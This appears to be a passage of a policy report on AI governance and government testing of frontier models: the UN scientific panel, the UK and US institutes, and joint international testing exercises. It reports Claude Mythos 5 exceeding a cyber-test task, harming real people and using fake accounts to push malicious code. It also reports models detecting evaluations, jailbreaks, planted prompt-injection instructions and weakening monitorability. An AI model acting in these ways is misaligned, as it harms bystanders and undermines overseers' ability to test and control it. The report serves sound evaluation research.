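Two assessments now exist, and they differ in scope largely as the proposal intended, but not in method. The UN panel covers more subjects, including languages, farming and children's rights. Both assessments come out every year, leave the final wording to experts, and have Bengio as chair or co-chair. Sharing a chair makes coordination easy, but if Bengio's judgement is wrong on some point, both reports may repeat the error. The first track was supposed to produce a text that governments had accepted sentence by sentence, and no assessment of AI yet has that approval.

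The lack of line-by-line government approval may matter less than it seems. American delegates helped approve the IPCC's recent summaries, but the United States still left the Paris climate agreement. Approving a summary commits the officials who do it more than their successors. Line-by-line negotiation would also be hard to fit into a yearly cycle in a field where evidence goes out of date within months.

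The panel's first report suggests that haste may now threaten its rigour more than politics does. The members published it before a planned wider consultation with outside experts, and it contains small errors. For instance, the summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while a later chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States only and since 1940. An IPCC review would very likely have caught this, but it would also have delayed the report for years, and most of the findings on AI agents would have been useless by then.

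Publishing preliminary reports can ease the conflict between speed and review. While states were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups release their own preliminary drafts every six months, as soon as the group approved them. Readers would get the evidence early and know that it might change. Calling the July report "preliminary" served a similar purpose. The UN has promised the first comprehensive report for 2027.

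### Should assessors stay away from regulation?

UN University argued in 2025 that scientific assessment of AI should be separate from regulation. The panel already follows this principle, since it neither sets nor enforces rules. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise their evidence.

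If a finding by the panel automatically triggered a ban or a duty to open data centres, governments would have a strong motive to nominate loyal members, and companies would have one to withhold data. Authors would know that their choice of words could trigger these measures. Keeping findings separate from obligations lets scientists report an uncomfortable result without also deciding what anyone must do about it.

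The IPCC seems at first to be a counterexample, because countries use part of its work to meet treaty obligations. It publishes guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories, which countries use to estimate their emissions. The basic method multiplies an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne. Countries with better data use more detailed versions. The rules of the Paris Agreement require countries to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines in their reports. Writing a method that states must follow has not stopped the IPCC from producing credible assessments.

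But teams of experts working under the UN climate convention, not the IPCC, review the reports. In 2008 a compliance body under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with its national system for compiling inventories. The IPCC took no part in that decision. Governments had also adopted the guidelines themselves, in a separate decision, so the scientists did not impose them.

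The guidelines therefore count against the strict version of the argument, in which assessors should have nothing to do with rules. They support a narrower version, in which scientists can write the method states use to measure themselves, provided that a different body decides to make it binding and a third judges whether a particular state has complied.

An AI body could do something similar, such as writing a standard method for counting the computing power used to train a model. This would resemble an emissions inventory fairly closely, since both turn physical activity into a total. A standard test of dangerous abilities would resemble it much less. An AI test can become too easy within two years, while the 2006 inventory guidelines are still in use after twenty. For either task, the panel would need a new instruction from the Assembly, because its present mandate is to analyse existing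 research. It has told member states that it is ready to take on new tasks.

### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The programme gave the panel an hour in plenary on the first morning, before discussions on AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights.

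The report gave speakers a common set of facts. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, built his opening speech around three warnings from the report, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power, and falsehoods as persuasive as the truth. He also called for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. This was his own proposal, since the panel had made no recommendations. The European Union stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The United States, which had voted against the panel, sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth.

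Views converged more on some of the panel's findings than on others. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the diplomats chairing the session saw convergence: AI's promise, provided that countries build capacity as well as access; the divides in computing power, data and skills; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. The first two closely match the panel's finding that the AI divide is about the ability to influence the technology as well as to use it. None of the four addresses the finding that developers decide what test data governments see.

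The match on capacity is weak evidence that the panel changed anyone's mind, because governments had already ranked capacity-building first in consultations during the six months before the session. Most other groups had put safety first. Governments took up the part of the report that supported what they wanted. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants gave the panel more credit, saying it had helped to widen the UN's conversation from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract. Both views may be right, because the session had no power to decide anything.

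### What the case informs

The panel's founding shows that states as different as China, Iran and the members of the European Union can support a common scientific body, and that a majority can set one up even when the country with the most AI companies objects. The majority can do this because the panel needs very little from those who object.

A majority of governments could create an international testing body in the same way, but their vote could not make American companies submit their models for testing. The 117 votes in favour of the panel are therefore little evidence of whether a testing body would have many models to test. The panel's account of missing test data helps to explain why somebody might want such a body, but not how it would get access to the models.

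The IPCC's inventory work, in which scientists supply the measuring method and leave the judging to others, is the more useful precedent for treaty verification. It is only a partial precedent, because an inventory starts with what a country reports about itself. Expert reviewers can find errors and gaps in that report, but neither the IPCC nor the UN panel has ever had the powers needed to find a data centre that a government deliberately left out.

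## The UK and US institutes: governments testing AI models

The UN panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Britain and the United States see more than most governments because their institutes test models directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Neither institute has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so almost everything they know about unreleased models comes from access that companies chose to give them.

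### How a government tests a model

The fullest account of the procedure is UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year. The tests have changed a great deal since then, but the steps probably still follow the same order.

A test starts with an access agreement. The institute wants the version of the model that the public will use and also a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It asks to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off and to train the model further. With only the public version, testers could not tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but refuses to use it. The difference matters because users often find ways around refusals. The institute also wants the company's evaluation staff to explain how to get the model to perform at its best.

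Both the institute and the companies have secrets to protect. Testers see a product that competitors would like to see, so the institute shows each group of staff only what they need and gives every company and every exercise a code name. The institute also seeks guarantees that the company will not log the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

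Testers then need a threat model, an account of how somebody could turn an ability into harm. For a cyberattack on a power station, it would describe the attacker, the steps of the attack, and the obstacles that AI might remove. The threat model determines which tasks are worth setting. If the feared attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and the institute suggests copying them from recorded sessions with real novices. If the attack needs several skills, the tests must cover them all, because the institute found that a model's results can vary greatly between areas of cyber work. When a harm is too dangerous to test directly, testers set a harmless task instead and ask specialists whether it is a fair substitute.

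The institute uses four main kinds of test:

- Automated question sets check whether a model can give instructions or solve problems in a subject such as chemistry. They are cheap and cover a lot of ground, but they do not resemble real use.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a long job. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of data.
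- Red teaming puts human experts in front of the model to look for weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the AI's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

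Uplift studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they are slow. The institute therefore planned to work in tiers, starting with quicker tests and moving to slower ones when the results were worrying.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tuning by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
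| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

The plan has an obvious weakness, which the institute acknowledged. If the cheap test misses an ability, nobody runs the expensive one.

Staff write and approve the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before the model arrives. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to single out the most compelling result afterwards.

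Once testers have the model, they try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They try different prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, and build software around it that lets it search the web, manage files or check its own work. Too little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they score it on the same tasks they used to tune it, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

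Even so, the institute said it was still far from being able to claim that its tests reached the limit of what a determined attacker might achieve. A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since a model that failed a task might have completed it if the testers had found the right approach.

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score, because the model either finds the data or does not. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so specialists write a marking guide, another AI model applies it, and staff check that model's marks against those of human experts. Staff also compare the results with those of people or earlier models, since a raw score of 40% means little alone. Partial marks show how close a model is to an ability it does not yet have.

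The UK institute reports to the developer before a model's release, and the developer decides what to do. The institute also publishes much of its methods and findings through Inspect, its free testing software, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) praises it for doing so. But it has said that it wants to tell companies enough to fix a problem without revealing its full methods, and some of its findings concern national security. Outsiders can therefore see much of the institute's work, but not the parts most relevant to weapons.

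### The UK institute's record

The UK institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first such summary it has made public. It employs over 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its 2025 budget was about £66 million. CEPA reports that the institute has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

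The UK institute has hired many researchers whom the richest technology companies also wanted. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it did so on lower salaries. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set the institute up, told CEPA that the causes were early political support, freedom to operate, money and talent. Other governments may struggle to copy this. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that many countries lack the funds and expertise to evaluate the latest systems.

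The institute's best-known result is an increase in the time its red teams needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, that time rose from minutes to several hours, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. According to the same announcement, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Several hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but a skilled team could finish it in a day.

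The institute's most recent work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), is more pessimistic. It draws on the institute's pre-deployment tests to examine whether a monitor, often another AI model, could catch an AI agent doing something it should not. It concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

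GPT-5 is the clearest case of testing that changed a product. Before OpenAI released it in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed. They would have let users get help with biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all. The company might have found some of them later anyway, and nobody can say whether a real attacker would have used one.

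Claude Mythos is a weaker example, although people cite it as often. Anthropic gave the institute access to the model in 2026, and within a week the institute warned publicly that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. But Anthropic had already decided that the model was too dangerous for general release, so the warning did not cause that decision. The warning was still useful because it gave other governments and infrastructure owners an independent reason to take the danger seriously.

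In July 2026 the institute had an accident of its own while testing Claude Mythos 5. It had given the model a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on, as was normal for its cyber tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

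The institute published an incident report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of the paused tests around the start of October. The institute deserves credit for its openness. An international body would have found the same accident much harder to handle, because its members would have had to settle which country's law applied and who owed the victims an explanation. Some members might also have opposed publishing anything.

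### CAISI and its tests of Chinese models

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and expanded its work on security and on helping industry write voluntary standards, but it continued to test models. That September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

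CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download and alter them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alongside four American ones. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

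The gaps in security were much wider. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading, and did so four times as often as the American models.

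The models are now out of date, but the design of CAISI's evaluation is still instructive. Measuring how many tasks a model solves is the same exercise whoever does it. Choosing to count one government's narratives and not another's is a political decision, even if CAISI counted them accurately. The jailbreak comparison falls in between. A company that sells access to a closed model can put filters around it, while a downloaded model arrives without any, so a large gap may reflect both the model and how the company delivers it. A buyer in an American agency needs to know about the gap whatever its cause, but a scientist comparing how well two companies train their models would want the causes separated.

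### From voluntary access towards licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its third section, as Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains, tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. They must then design a framework under which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a company can give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. (An earlier draft had allowed up to 90.)

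The order states explicitly that it creates no licence or permit. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invokes no existing statute that would allow this and Congress has not passed a new one.

Within two weeks, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said this should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

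In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it private.

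Conner, writing for Lawfare in October, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. So does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted it when Trump signed the order. They have a good case, since the government decided twice in one month who could use a leading model. But an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, and outsiders do not even know which models this framework covers.

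Before June 2026, when a developer shared a model with CAISI, that was fairly good evidence that companies will cooperate with government testers when they have a choice. A developer that shares one now may be doing so because of export controls, so its cooperation is evidence that a government can pressure its own companies into cooperating. Europe has written its pressure into law, which at least lets companies know what the government can demand.

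In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. One reason was "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House also wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so Washington may not have been the only obstacle to UK testing.

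The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the administration had withdrawn its request. Britain had no right of access to invoke in the meantime. The world's best-regarded testing institute had lost access to new models because of a request that was not legally binding, even though Britain shares intelligence with the United States.

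### Can a national body inform a neutral one?

CAISI openly promotes American interests in the international network of institutes. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It promises in a single sentence to advocate for both American interests and "gold-standard measurement science".

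These aims can coexist, since an institute that serves its country's interests can still test models accurately. National interest can more easily influence which models it tests, which questions it asks and which results it publishes than the accuracy of each test. If CAISI publishes every weakness it finds in Chinese models but reports those in American models privately to the companies, each finding could be correct and the overall picture still misleading.

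A neutral body should therefore ask whether other people can repeat the test. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation does better on this measure than one might expect, because the models are public and a laboratory in Brazil or China can download them and rerun the public benchmarks. The UK institute's work on GPT-5 was less partisan and probably more valuable, but outsiders cannot repeat it, because publishing the details would help people build weapons and OpenAI has since fixed the flaws. Anyone writing an international assessment would have to trust the result or ask a second institute with its own access to check it.

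Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that Britain could be an "honest broker", because the institute has the talent and comes from neither AI superpower. Europe and much of Asia may well accept it in that role, but China would be harder to persuade. In late 2025 the institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Bradley told CEPA that the institute's partnership with Washington rests on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The September episode also suggested that the American government can interrupt the institute's supply of models. Bradley can imagine Britain warning China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help to build a biological weapon. Such a warning would not require much trust, because China could then run its own tests. Accepting the institute's verdict on a Chinese model would require more.

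Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which sells checks on AI systems. This might be good economic policy, but it would make the institute less suitable as a neutral judge of testing methods, since it would have an interest in other countries adopting the methods British firms sell.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model 300 times on tasks that could lead it to do something dangerous, and it never does. If the runs are independent and the model has a 1% chance of failing on each, the chance of no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For a large number of runs with no failures, testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of runs.

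A 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures if people made a million similar requests. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They can do that many with automated questions, but not with expert red teaming, in which the institute usually tries each scenario once.

The runs also need to be independent. If the 300 runs are 30 prompts repeated ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the testers have only 30 separate pieces of evidence. Thirty clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

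The July accident shows how easily a short test can miss a problem. Nine failures in 43 runs is a failure rate of about 21%. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate had been 1%, 43 runs would have produced no failures about 65% of the time, and the institute might never have learned that its model could attack strangers.

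The UK institute reports how long skilled people need to find a jailbreak, which is a better measure of the risk of deliberate misuse than a failure rate. Ordinary users run into failures at random, but an attacker searches for one that works and then uses it repeatedly. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts is of little use if an attacker can find one that works within an afternoon and post it online.

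All these calculations depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which has become harder to defend since the UK institute's first year. The institute said that year that the science was not mature enough to certify a model as safe, and it has never claimed that it could do so.

### Models that notice the test

Both scientific assessments warned that models can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one pre-release test in 2026, the UK institute found that in 96% of runs a leading model considered whether it might be under evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

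A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema is right that readers need this estimate to know how far to discount the company's other results.

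If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only 30 of 300 clean runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs set no limit, and more runs would not help because the model would recognise those too.

In the July accident, a model may have behaved worse because it was being tested, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave too well under test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for the UK institute. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm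 real people, so a belief that nobody was real may not excuse its behaviour. Models from other companies did similar things, though to a lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that too easily convinces itself it is in a simulation is dangerous in the real world. Evaluation awareness mainly reduces the value of tests that find no harmful behaviour. A model that does something harmful under test has still shown that it can, and perhaps that it will.

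The institute and Anthropic have already faced this problem. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work, and XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at noticing a test. Counting failures cannot show which explanation is right, because failures would fall in either case. Testers would have to vary how realistic the situation looks or examine the model's internal activity, and a developer would have to give them the access to do so.

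Tests of skill are less distorted than tests of conduct when a model detects that it is being tested. A model that finds the hidden data has the skill, whether or not it detected the test. A model could still fail on purpose, which is one reason testers value the helpful-only version and the chance to train the model themselves.

### Willing firms and unwilling states

The two institutes have settled some questions that were open in 2023. Governments can hire people who test frontier models well, work to a company's release schedule and find serious flaws the company missed. Several competing firms will give these testers early access and fix the flaws they find. An international testing body could reasonably expect the same from willing companies if it had similar money and freedom to hire. That is a demanding condition, since both institutes belong to rich countries with close ties to the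 companies.

The record offers almost no evidence about gaining access to unwilling states. CAISI was able to test DeepSeek's models without China's cooperation only because the company had already published them. It learned nothing about models that Chinese developers have not released. When the White House objected to British testing, the UK institute had to wait for it to change its mind, and an inspectorate that depended on the inspected state in the same way would be of little use.

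Some of the methods that make cooperative testing work would help a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty. To gain time, the UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that resembles the model the company will release. It admitted that nobody had defined how similar the two must be. Testing a proxy is sensible when a regulator is working with a cooperative company, but under a treaty it would let a government submit a safe model and deploy a different one.

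Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full capabilities, raises an even more awkward problem for a treaty. Testers get their best results when they have the helpful-only version of a model, with the safeguards off, and permission to train it further. OpenAI can give a few dozen vetted British officials access to this version, but a treaty that relied on the same method would require the United States and China to give each other's experts access to the most dangerous form of their best models.

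## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

The UK and US institutes both belong to the closest thing to an international testing body. Ten governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The members' institutes do the testing and have published three joint exercises.

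### Ten members and a new name

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that the US commerce secretary announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but Kenya took the last of the initial places.

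The United States was the Network's first chair. The members' mission statement, quoted in NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), describes the Network as "a forum". The members chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible.

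A week later, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the US institute's future, and Britain's apparent move away from compelling developers to submit models for testing, might hamper this cooperation. The US institute survived, though in 2025 both it and the UK institute dropped "safety" from their names. The Network also dropped the word at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as of name. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026.

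### November 2024: one model, three institutes

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about the model, so they used well-known public tests that were probably too easy for it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. Only the US institute ran a third test, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

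| Institute | Maths score | Reading score (F1) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. A correct solution counts as wrong if the program fails to extract the answer, or if the model reaches the length limit before giving it. Once the teams had aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

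The reading scores differed for another reason. They were measured in F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The US institute spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the British institute gave it very little help. The US score was 9.4 points higher, though neither institute had made a mistake. If a regulation had set the pass mark at 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

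### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which had two strands. In the larger one, the institutes examined whether a model's protections against misuse still work in languages other than English. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and "jailbreaking", which here meant attempts to make a model override its instructions.

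Singapore tested two AI models in all ten languages and had a third model judge the answers. Staff at the participating institutes then marked the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in the other languages than in English, and their protection was weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy, however, they did worse in English.

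The averages obscure some large differences between languages. In Japan's analysis, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A developer that tested the model only in English would have badly underestimated how often such attempts succeed in Japanese.

Most of the differences between languages were real. When an answer was acceptable in English and unacceptable in another language, or the reverse, the model had usually written something different. But the testers found several other causes:

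- Translation changed some questions. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent.
- The law differs between countries. The Canadian team pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no test of respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired.
- Human markers disagreed. When a model described ways to disable copyright protection, the French marker thought the answer detailed enough to be of practical use, and the English marker did not.
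- The AI judge missed violations. One model was told to keep the password "Delta012" secret, and it replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the secret was safe.

The judge's only mistakes were to accept answers that people rejected. Of 400 answers in Japanese from one of the models, human markers rejected 81, and the judge had accepted 40 of those. For the other model, it had accepted 19 of the 30 that people rejected. An institute that relied on this judge alone would have made both models look safer than they were. The human marks were not fully independent, because the Japanese markers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided.

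The other strand covered cybersecurity. France supplied its own test, Japan and South Korea translated tasks, and the UK ran the tests on Mistral Large (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The United States and Singapore contributed advice and analysis. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts at the start, which saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results in November.

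The Network tested in Chinese without China's participation. Australia handled Mandarin and Canada handled Cantonese, using native speakers. A testing body can therefore test in a language even if the government of the country where most speakers live does not take part, provided that the model is available.

### July 2025: AI agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, as the largest that members have run. The listed participants came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not listed, although the testers used a version of one cybersecurity test from CAISI, the US institute. CAISI was changing its name and priorities that summer, but nothing published links this to its absence.

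Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent but a file or website contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group the risk was less obvious, as when an agent had to post tweets from a file and one of them contained a password. The agents' tools were simulated, so they could do no real damage.

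The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had in February. The larger of the two models passed about 46% on average across languages, and the smaller about 23%. The models and tasks had changed since February, so the figures do not measure how much less safe tools make a model.

The pass rates also reflect the agents' capability, not just their safety. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. The Canadian testers saw agents start harmful tasks in Farsi and then fail to finish them, whereas in English they often finished. The testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret, and wanted a separate rate for each kind of task.

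Having learned from February, the organisers used two AI judges and kept the judges' verdicts separate from the human markers' worksheets. The judges still disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually more lenient than the markers, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two openly available models 40 tasks from Cybench, a hard set of hacking challenges, and 79 from an easier set called Intercode. After running a common baseline, each institute varied different settings. Colleagues in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the logs.

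In one series of runs, the better model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier set and 11% on Cybench, compared with 57% and 8% for the other model. The choice of test affected the score more than anything else the institutes varied. Doubling the amount of text the better model could process had almost no effect. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect overall, because the agents usually managed without it.

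Luck affects the result of a single attempt, which matters for anyone who wants to repeat such a test. Each model had ten attempts at every task, and on roughly half of the Intercode tasks it succeeded in some and failed in others. Two institutes that each allowed one attempt could easily get opposite results on those tasks, even if neither made a mistake. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

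Some of the tests were also broken. One Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser. A search of the Intercode logs found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. If every institute used the same faulty test, their results would agree but would all underestimate the model.

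In the write-up's detailed results, the model labelled E gets worse as the testers raise its "temperature", a setting for randomness, while model F hardly changes. The list of key findings and the UK institute's summary both mix up the two models. The error matters little in practice, but the Network has not named the models, so other laboratories cannot rerun the test to settle the discrepancy or check the scores. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the main aim as improving methods, "not ranking models". Anonymity suits that aim and probably makes it easier for governments to take part.

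### The agreements of 2026

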